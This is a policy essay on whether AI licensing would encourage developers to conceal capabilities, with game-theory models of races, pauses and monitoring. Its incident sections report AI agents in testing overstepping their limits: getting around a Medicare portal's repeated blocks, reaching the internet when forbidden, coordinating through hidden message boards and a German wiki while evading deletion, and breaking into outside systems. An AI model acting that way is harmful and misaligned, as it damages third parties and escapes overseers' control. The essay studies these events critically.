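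OpenAI made a similar disclosure about GPT-6 Astra. It first publicised the model's mathematical ability, saying it had solved ten long-standing problems for about $2,000 each, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026). A few days later, on August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking ability, a conclusion it had reached only the night before.

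On September 1, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach that level. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

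The first evidence was Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. In separate tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a web browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

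A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could have dismissed the perfect score as contaminated and stopped there. OpenAI also chose to report the results with Astra's advanced hacking functions switched on, which made the model look more dangerous, although most customers would get a version without them.

The designation also led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release, restrict its most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, and warn customers that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. This looks like a working capability threshold, since the developer reported crossing it and accepted some delay. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided when its safeguards were good enough. It declared Astra safe enough to release in the same post that rated it Critical. A developer has less to fear from reporting a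 bad result when it also judges that result.

### Why advertise a dangerous model?

Hacking ability has commercial value because a model that can find a flaw is useful to the company that has to fix it. Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programme both offer this dangerous skill to defenders. If Anthropic had kept quiet about Mythos, it would also have hidden the model's main attraction from those customers.

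Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in what could be the largest offering ever. A company seeking investors has little reason to look weaker than its rivals.

Even some unflattering disclosures helped with sales. *Path to Astra* says that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after off-limits targets in 56 percent of tests that OpenAI modelled on an earlier hacking incident. That figure is alarming for a model already in use, but it appears next to Astra's figure of zero. The post also says that Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking work, compared with 59 percent for Sol.

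All this is good evidence that developers won't systematically play down abilities that customers want. It is much weaker evidence about abilities that hardly anyone pays for, such as help with making a pathogen. Critics of licensing can therefore fairly say that the companies chose to be open about the kind of danger that was easiest to disclose.

They can also say that no licence was at stake, which is true of Mythos in April but less clearly true of Astra. In June the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models, and it later told OpenAI to pause the release of more powerful ones, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. On July 28, Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) described OpenAI as pushing for government approval to release its most powerful model publicly. So when OpenAI published its warning about Astra ten days later, it already knew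 that officials might hold up a release.

Astra is therefore the stronger counterexample, but it is still imperfect. Developers had begun sharing models with government evaluators under the June voluntary framework, so officials might have found the hacking ability themselves. If OpenAI expected that, it had little to lose by announcing the ability first and probably earned some goodwill.

### The June 2026 restriction

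The restriction on Anthropic is the closest thing so far to a test of the critics' claim. Anthropic had advertised what its models could do, and for 18 days it needed a government licence to supply two of them to foreigners.

The order, dated June 12, covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government had not published the text when Just Security examined the case in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The stated reason therefore came from Anthropic, which said the order cited "national security authorities". Officials were reportedly concerned about a way to bypass the models' safeguards.

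According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which tells a particular company that particular exports need a licence. Anthropic needed a licence to export the models, re-export them or transfer them within a country. The requirement covered foreign nationals anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. Mayer Brown called the step unprecedented and said it created uncertainty for cloud computing as well as AI.

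US export controls led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The Commerce Department allowed the company to supply certain trusted partners before lifting the controls. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

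According to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, the order came ten days after the executive order of June 2. That executive order had expressly declined to authorise mandatory licensing. A developer watching these events could reasonably conclude that it might need a licence even without a licensing law.

The case gives critics some support. A way around a model's safeguards matters only if the model can do something dangerous, and Anthropic had said publicly that Mythos could. If the company had said nothing in April, officials might have worried less in June. But they might equally have learned about the hacking ability from customers or their own testers, and a company that appeared to have hidden it would probably have waited longer than 18 days.

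Anthropic also could not have exempted its models by scoring lower on a test, because the letter named two models already in use and set no test score. The most obvious way for a developer to avoid a similar letter would be to keep quiet about failed safeguards, which is not the kind of concealment critics usually describe.

No developer visibly disclosed less about capabilities in the months that followed. OpenAI issued its two warnings about Astra. In its August 14 risk report, Anthropic revealed an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared more powerful than Mythos, and raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also let METR examine its internal data from August to October.

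The restriction may still have had an effect, because anything a developer withheld because of it would be missing from the public record. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, so the company had little to lose from a ban on supplying the model to foreign customers. Other pressures that summer, such as a serious hacking incident at OpenAI or Anthropic's preparations to sell shares, could also have led the companies to disclose more than they otherwise would have.

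### Models the public cannot use

METR's January 2025 article "AI models can be dangerous before public deployment" argued that testing models just before release is not enough. A company may use its best model for months before anyone outside sees it, and during that time the model can write code, run experiments and help train its successor. After its troubles in the summer of 2026, OpenAI expressed a related view in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which described new urgency about safeguards at every stage of training.

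Most of what outsiders know about the gap between internal and public models comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR learned of three recent unreleased models. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Model 2 became public in mid-August and METR's report appeared on November 5, so the public learned of each model within about three months of it finishing training. METR also found an unreleased model from 2022.

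Data from Anthropic's internal models make it harder to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace. Someone who saw only the public models could still argue this, as thezvi points out, but he thinks the internal data rule it out. The data are less decisive than he suggests, because adding the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration only slightly, well within METR's margin of error.

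Staff believed they had a better model than the public did. Those who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence because staff gave them casually in Slack polls and because an individual's productivity is not the same as the company's.

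Anthropic gave METR extensive information: benchmark scores for internal models, training compute figures, records of how much AI agents cost to run, and about 15 interviews with key staff. It withheld some relevant information it considered too sensitive, and the interviews avoided particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic could also delete anything from METR's report of about 100 pages. METR's only protection was the right to say how much access it had, that Anthropic had made deletions, and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's findings did depend on that material.

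McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In his statement, which ETV Bharat reproduced, he said the deleted details were commercially sensitive and useful to developers who wanted to go faster. Both are reasons to keep secrets from competitors, with or without regulation. An observer therefore can't infer from a developer's public silence what it would tell a regulator in confidence.

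Anthropic's treatment of Model 2 therefore does not fit the concealment claim well. The company voluntarily disclosed the model's existence within weeks, and none of these accounts suggests that it failed to give a regulator required notice. thezvi praised the August report for revealing alarming things Anthropic could have left out. thezvi was assuming, though, that the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it", which a regulator would need some way to check.

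The evidence is also lopsided, because METR's November report covers only Anthropic, which invited the investigation. The size of the gap at a company that admits no outside investigators is unknown, and the companies with the most to hide would be the least likely to invite them. OpenAI did let one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, attack its internal monitoring for three weeks. They found several new weaknesses but were not asked to measure how far OpenAI's internal models were ahead of its public ones.

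### Break-ins reported late

Developers have been much slower to report what their models did to other people. In the best-documented case, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) broke into an Australian government website in June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the dates, most of which come from papers a minister later tabled in parliament.

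OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending in an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent tried a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal repeatedly blocked the agent, which found a way around the blocks. The agent read public and non-public files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

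| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 18 (June 19 in Australia) | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI has recorded the breach internally by this date | 55 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 84 |
| September 11 | Staff read the email | 85 |
| September 15 | Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 89 |
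| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 93 |
| September 24 | Albanese makes it public | 98 |

For about two-thirds of the 84 days before the email, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. It found the breach only when, after a more serious incident in July, it reviewed what it called "billions" of test and training runs. An honest report to a regulator in July would have left the breach out. Licensing rules that rely on developers' reports can therefore miss breaches even when nobody is hiding anything.

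The other 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it had wanted to give the agencies a full account, and admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Altman had met Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, earlier in September, and Marles said Altman did not mention the breach. The email eventually went to an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day.

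On September 16, six days after the email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports, none of which covered the Australian case. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that the framework puts incidents affecting outsiders on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Security researchers often delay publication so that the owner can repair a flaw before criminals learn of it. This is a good reason to delay telling the public about an incident, but not to delay telling the website's owner.

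The Australian government did not rush to publish either. On September 18, Garrett McDonald, the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia, wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to say nothing publicly without "mutual agreement". His agency had rated the incident as low impact. A regulator can have its own reasons to keep bad news quiet, so reporting to a government won't necessarily inform the public or other countries.

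OpenAI searched its records after a break-in in July at Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data. It didn't realise that its agents were responsible until a week afterwards, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using a message board to move through the network. The staff on duty decided that the test could continue.

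These warnings became public because OpenAI put them in its own technical report. OpenAI also acknowledged in the report that the agents had got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company, and an account at another service that it did not name. But Modal's chief technology officer had already confirmed the breach of the customer's systems to journalists in July, while OpenAI was seeking approval for its release. The pending approval gave OpenAI a motive to keep quiet about the extent of the hacking, but nothing published shows that it acted on that motive.

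OpenAI apparently chose not to disclose one episode involving its agents, according to a September article by Fortune (2026). Researchers found that the agents had been leaving messages for one another on a German wiki, and that one posted a workaround when the moderators began deleting pages in June. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors with known links to OpenAI looked at the site, which the researchers took as a sign that employees had found out and shut the agents down. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't establish who at OpenAI knew what, or whether anyone there considered disclosing the episode.

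OpenAI has also released less than some officials wanted. In August, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked the company for logs of the July incidents. In a September 2 letter, he called its reply insufficient because it left out the logs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). He acknowledged that the reply revealed significant security errors, including agents that OpenAI had failed to isolate properly.

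Jose and Thomas note that Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their agents accessed outside systems. They describe late disclosure as a pattern at OpenAI in particular.

Late incident reports are only indirect evidence for the claim about thresholds. A break-in is embarrassing and may be a crime (Australia set up a task force partly to find out whether OpenAI had broken the law), and companies in every industry are slow to report such things. But an agent that gets past a government's defences has also shown it can hack under realistic conditions, and a regulator deciding whether the model was over a capability threshold would want to know promptly.

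### Arguments over broken promises

Disclosure also matters for checking whether companies keep their published commitments. In autumn 2026, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed complaints about Anthropic, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at length. thezvi reports the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

Calvin complained, among other things, that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop, on its own if necessary, when it could not show that the risks were under control. Anthropic made this change openly, which it could do because it writes its own policy. Developers could not drop a licensing law's requirements this way, so they would be more tempted to hide capabilities than they are now. Their record under voluntary rules is therefore weaker evidence of how they would behave under licensing.

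Another complaint was about the separate "frontier compliance framework" that Anthropic wrote for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Calvin said that this framework was weaker than Anthropic's main policy and contained nothing binding about internal deployment. If he is right, the state would find it hard to accuse Anthropic of breaking the framework by using a model such as Model 2. A law that holds companies to whatever they promise gives them a reason to promise less, which they can do without being dishonest.

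Calvin also objected to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that break-ins by its models were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of tests. Anthropic later backed away from this explanation. The company had disclosed the incidents, so the dispute was about how to interpret them. A regulator would face similar disputes, because a developer can report all the facts and still describe them in the way that suits it best.

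Amodei answered by listing decisions that had hurt Anthropic in some way, including its support for SB 53, its very strict filtering of biological questions and its delay in releasing Mythos. thezvi agrees that these decisions hurt Anthropic and doesn't regard any of them as a scheme, though he thinks circumstances forced several of them.

Outsiders have found it easier to check the reasoning in Anthropic's reports than the company's good faith. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research because the model could not easily replace entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's tests of this had become too easy to be informative, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The argument covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and Anthropic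 had already announced Mythos by the time METR (2026) published its review in May. METR said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its risk report.

Whether Anthropic has crossed one of its own research thresholds is also still disputed. After METR's November report suggested that it might have, McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its safety policy. That analysis will show how Anthropic interprets a threshold when outsiders have already seen much of the evidence.

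Companies sometimes report their own lapses. Anthropic's August report disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not been running on conversations with its contractors. The lapse lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. It affected 133 million conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic published this voluntarily, though an employee could perhaps have exposed it, which is one reason whistleblower rules matter. The Next Web considered it the most serious disclosure in the report, but most press coverage led with the company's higher estimate of misalignment risk.

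## Would suspicion of hidden projects speed up the race?

If developers hide capabilities and their rivals suspect it, an arms race follows only if the suspicion changes what the rivals do. That depends on what they would have done if they had trusted each other. A simple two-player game helps to work this out.

Two countries, A and B, have agreed to hold back the most dangerous kinds of AI development. Each can keep the agreement or race in secret. The table shows hypothetical payoffs, with A's listed first.

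| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each country does best if both hold back and worst if it holds back alone. If A thinks B is holding back with probability q, holding back is worth 4q to A on average, while racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2. Holding back is the better choice when q is above two-thirds.

A country that was 75 percent sure its rival would hold back would therefore hold back too. If a rumour about a hidden data centre, even a false one, cut that confidence to 60 percent, the country would race, and its rival would then have good reason to race as well. In this situation, which economists call an assurance game, the critics are right that suspicion alone can start a race.

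The worse a country would fare by holding back alone, the more confident it must be that its rival will hold back too. If its payoff from holding back alone is −4 instead of 0, it must be 86 percent sure, and if the payoff is 1, it need only be 50 percent sure. Inspections can help even if they miss a lot. Suppose A is 60 percent sure that B is holding back, and inspectors who would find a hidden project half the time find nothing. A's confidence should then rise to 75 percent, which is enough for A to hold back if its payoff from holding back alone is 0.

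If the payoff for racing against a country that holds back rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 3q + 2, which is more than the 4q from holding back for any q. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country races even if it is certain that the other is complying, so suspicion can't make a race more likely.

### Which game is it?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that people who want their own country to race to AGI, meaning AI that matches humans at most intellectual work, treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma. They reject that view, partly because they think racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defends the prisoner's dilemma view with a formula in which a country's security is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so any country that pauses alone loses security. But the formula leaves out the danger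 of the technology itself, which is the main reason to pause.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that earn more as their technology advances, but each advance also raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low compared with the extra profit, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. Suspicion that a rival is secretly continuing therefore matters most when developers believe the technology is very dangerous.

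Some AI company leaders say they would prefer a pause if all their competitors paused too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, somebody asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause under that condition. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Their answers fit an assurance game, but they committed neither company to anything, so they are weak evidence of what either would do.

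*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also offers a little experimental evidence. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind that paid more immediately but built up a risk to themselves. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The researchers concluded that participants made unsafe choices partly because of their opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, and not only because of a taste for risk. This supports the critics' psychological argument, although people playing for modest stakes may behave differently from a government or a company board.

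### Trust, detection and delay

Monitoring can make an agreement work even in a prisoner's dilemma. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between a leading country and a follower to pause frontier AI. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2 and leaves the other with 0.6. If monitors detect the cheating in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0.

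With a chance p of being caught, cheating is worth 3.2(1 − p) + 1.0p. That equals 2.5 when p is about 32 percent, so catching a third of cheats in time would deter a country that cares only about its average payoff. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, and a nervous rival might not accept those odds. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium in Gan's game, because if each country expects the other to race, neither gains by holding back. Monitoring therefore makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee that two suspicious governments will choose it.

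Suspicion also becomes harder to manage as a pause goes on, because countries keep adding chips. In Gan's example, a follower that started cheating on the first day would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, but one that started after two years would need only 5.7. The leader would have less time to react, so monitoring must become more intensive and expensive. The agreement is worth its cost for just under 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would be worthwhile for almost 32 months, and if monitoring cost twice as much, it would never be worthwhile. The payoffs and costs are illustrative, so these exact durations mean little.

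*Racing to Ruin* finds a similar problem when firms learn only after a random delay that a rival has stopped. If the news arrives slowly enough, racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium, even when the firms would have stopped if they could see each other perfectly. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. If firms have little trust that the rival is not a fanatic, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. With a lot of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

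At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make an early stop harder to sustain, because each firm would rather wait for proof that its rival has stopped than stop first. An early stop becomes sustainable again only when detection is faster still. A regulator that improved monitoring a little might therefore see no benefit, or even a setback, though this result comes from a model in which stopping is permanent.

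### Knowing more about a rival can raise the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that secrecy can make a race safer, although critics usually assume it makes one more dangerous. In the paper's model, several teams are racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

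A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to every other team, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e, where s is the safety level and e is the enmity between teams. But the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n with n teams. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en), though s cannot exceed 1. With two teams, maximum enmity and µ = 2, each team chooses complete safety.

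If each team knows only its own capability, it cuts corners when it is weak, so a reckless team wins only if its rivals are weak too. If teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader cuts corners when its lead over the second team is small, even if both are very capable, because a close rival could overtake it by taking slightly more risk.

The table applies their formulas to two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows only its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
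|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

*Chance of an AI disaster*

Teams that know each other's capabilities are more dangerous than teams that keep them secret in the top row, but safer in the bottom row, where the teams are less hostile. The safest case is always the one where no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, but a regulator can hardly prevent developers from knowing how good their own models are. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a related result, that a moratorium is stable in more cases when countries are less certain who is ahead.

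The model is only a partial answer to the critics. Its teams can cut corners but can't pause or sign an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can prevent teams from building the trust an agreement needs. The teams also know how capable their rivals are on average, so the model leaves out the kind of suspicion the critics mean, where one side wrongly believes that the other is far ahead.

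*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In the earlier model the country with the highest score always wins, but here a higher score only makes winning more likely, by an amount that depends on a parameter called decisiveness, m. If one country's score is 0.1 higher than its rival's, its chance of winning is about 52 percent when m is 1, 65 percent when m is 6 and 88 percent when m is 20.

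Openness then leads countries to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to sacrifice safety to get ahead if they learn they are close. In a simulation with high enmity, openness was more dangerous than secrecy when m was above about 6, and secrecy was more dangerous at lower values.

Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when countries know fairly well what more effort will achieve, and low when research results are hard to predict. Larger training runs have produced better models quite reliably, which suggests that m is high and that openness between close rivals is therefore dangerous. But a new algorithm could let a follower leap ahead. Critics of regulation can conclude from this work, at most, that extra secrecy sometimes makes a race more dangerous.

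### Can two firms slow down without a treaty?

A more recent model does allow developers to pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than a firm's top speed. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

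The result depends on how high the risk is when firms outrun safety. At low risk, racing is an equilibrium and the two firms can't sustain a permanent slowdown. At intermediate risk, they might race, or they might keep pace with safety, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. At high risk, all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is. The firms care only about profit and no government is involved, so the result is a reason to think that mutual restraint can sometimes hold without outside enforcement.

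However, the main result assumes that each firm can always see its rival's capability and the state of safety knowledge, which real developers can't. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also study a version in which capability stays hidden for a fixed time before the firm deploys the model. In this version, a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lasting lead before its rival notices. The rival may then race in response, but it has already fallen behind.

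The next table shows results from their formulas for a constant level of risk, with parameters from one of their examples. A unit of time is how long a racing firm would take to multiply its profit by about seven if its rival made no progress.

| Risk of disaster per unit of time when ahead of safety | If firms see everything | Longest hidden period at which pacing still works |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Racing | None |
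| 0.6 | Racing or pacing | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | Racing or pacing | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | Racing or pacing | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | Pacing | Any |

So the result still partly holds when capability is hidden. Companies can sustain pacing with any delay when risk is high, but only with a short delay when risk is intermediate. Racing together is also an equilibrium at every level of risk with any delay, although Fudenberg and Koh use a less demanding definition of equilibrium for this version. They suggest that placing a third-party evaluator, such as METR, inside each company could make pacing easier by revealing internal progress sooner.

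Two assumptions in the analysis favor pacing. It assumes that every hidden model eventually becomes public, so it doesn't cover a project that a state conceals indefinitely. It also assumes that hidden models earn nothing and endanger nobody until their developers deploy them, whereas METR has argued that a model can be dangerous even when a company uses it only in-house.

The model has no false alarms either, since a firm that complies never looks as if it is cheating. The monitors in Gan's model also report only real violations. Both models therefore test whether the temptation to cheat would destroy an agreement, but not whether unfounded suspicion would. A well-known historical case offers evidence about unfounded suspicion.

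### The missile gap

In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", referring to intercontinental ballistic missiles, which could carry nuclear weapons to the United States. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of them as early as 1959. The United States tested its first in 1958 and rapidly built more. By 1961, when it learned the estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four.

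This is good evidence that a false belief about a secretive rival can contribute to an arms race. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States might not have taken such a risky course if it had known the truth, and that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race.

But it doesn't fit the claim about AI regulation well. No treaty limited these missiles or gave the Soviet Union a reason to hide them, so regulation can't have caused the secrecy. The Soviet Union also used secrecy to look stronger than it was, while a developer trying to avoid a licence would want to look weaker. A rival that believed the developer's low test score would feel less pressure to hurry. A rival would speed up only if it realised the score was misleading or assumed that everybody was cheating.

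The timing doesn't fully fit this explanation either. The United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so it built over 95 percent of them after learning that the Soviet Union had hardly any. Fear of the gap may have started programmes that were then hard to stop, but something other than uncertainty must have kept them going. The Soviet Union also launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in the same month as Khrushchev's boast. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat Sputnik as a separate example, in which a public demonstration of ability started a space race. Because the two events came so close together, it is hard to separate the American reaction to Sputnik from the reaction to uncertainty about Soviet missiles.

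Fear of a hidden project also played a part in the first nuclear race. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

South Africa's government, by contrast, put secrecy ahead of speed when it worked on nuclear weapons from 1971, and it had built six by 1990. The United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa, but the programme did not prompt South Africa's rivals to build weapons of their own, because they didn't know how far it had got. A well-hidden project can therefore avoid prompting rivals to speed up.

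### Racing with and without a treaty

The main reply to the critics is that AI developers are already racing. With no treaty in place, leading companies replace their best models within months, and Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh also cite a statement on pacing the frontier signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. Critics therefore need to show that a treaty would make the race worse than it is now.

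The payoffs in the first table suggest how unreliable a treaty could be and still be worth having. A country that complies gets 4 if its rival also complies and 0 if its rival cheats, compared with 2 in an open race, so it is better off with the treaty if the rival is more likely than not to comply. If inspectors catch half of all cheats early enough for the country to start racing on equal terms, the treaty is worth having as long as the chance that the rival complies is above one-third.

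AI development is already partly secret without a treaty, since companies keep their best internal models from competitors for commercial reasons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing itself is likely to promote secrecy. In nuclear physics, for example, American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission in 1939, but American scientists began concealing theirs around 1940, when a bomb came to look achievable. No regulator had asked them to report anything. The effect of a treaty therefore depends on how much secrecy it would add and how much its declarations and inspections would remove.

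A badly designed treaty could still make the race worse. Strict limits without inspections would give each side a new reason to hide its work without helping it find out what the other was doing. A treaty might also make it more alarming to discover a rival's large project. Today such a discovery only confirms that the rival is competing, but if the rival had promised not to build the project, the country that found it would also learn that the rival's promises are worthless, and it may give up on restraint altogether. None of these models includes that effect.

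### What if only one side complies?

Critics respond to the argument that everyone is racing anyway by saying that a treaty restrains only those who comply, so it would slow the more honest or more closely watched country while the other carried on. Koonin makes a version of this argument, expecting that democracies would comply visibly and that authoritarian states would treat compliance as optional.

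This objection is serious, but it differs from the claim that regulation would speed everyone up. If one side slows down and the other continues as before, the race as a whole is no faster. The danger is that the side that didn't slow down wins, or that the compliant side later has to rush to catch up.

Gan's model gives some idea of how quickly this would happen. The follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower loses that source of new ideas, so it needs 12 months to catch up rather than six. A leader could therefore pause briefly on its own without falling behind. A follower that did more of its own research would catch up sooner.

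Being overtaken does not always decide the race, either. In the same example, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final level of capability first, about four months after it restarts. This assumes that the leader has kept its chips and can return to full speed at once. Finishing first would not help if the follower could use its temporary lead to do lasting harm.

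One-sided restraint can even reduce the overall risk. Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 80 percent if both countries race, 29 percent if only the leader pauses for a year to work on safety, and 27 percent if both do. But these figures assume that the first country to finish somehow removes the danger from the other. When both countries pause for two years, the chance of catastrophe is 7 percent if that assumption holds and 79 percent if the follower keeps going until it finishes too.

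In the model, some rules on the leader alone are harmful. A monthly ceiling on risk lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the overall risk, because it slows the leader at a late stage, when the follower can catch up and will then have very capable systems too. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives another reason to worry about a narrowing gap. In its model, a very hostile country that is close behind will use a risky technology before it is safe, while one that is far behind or only moderately hostile will wait unless it catches up.

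A treaty can address this by letting the compliant side stop complying. Gan's agreement works only because a country that catches its rival cheating restarts its own programme, and is better off doing so than waiting. The country must therefore find out in time, and the present US-China talks do nothing to ensure that it would. Inspections that reassure a rival may also expose military secrets.

A treaty can also reward the weaker side for complying. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides keep the pact out of self-interest, so it doesn't depend on the follower's honesty or on an outside enforcer. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two countries is in a middle range.

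## Could a hidden AI project be found?

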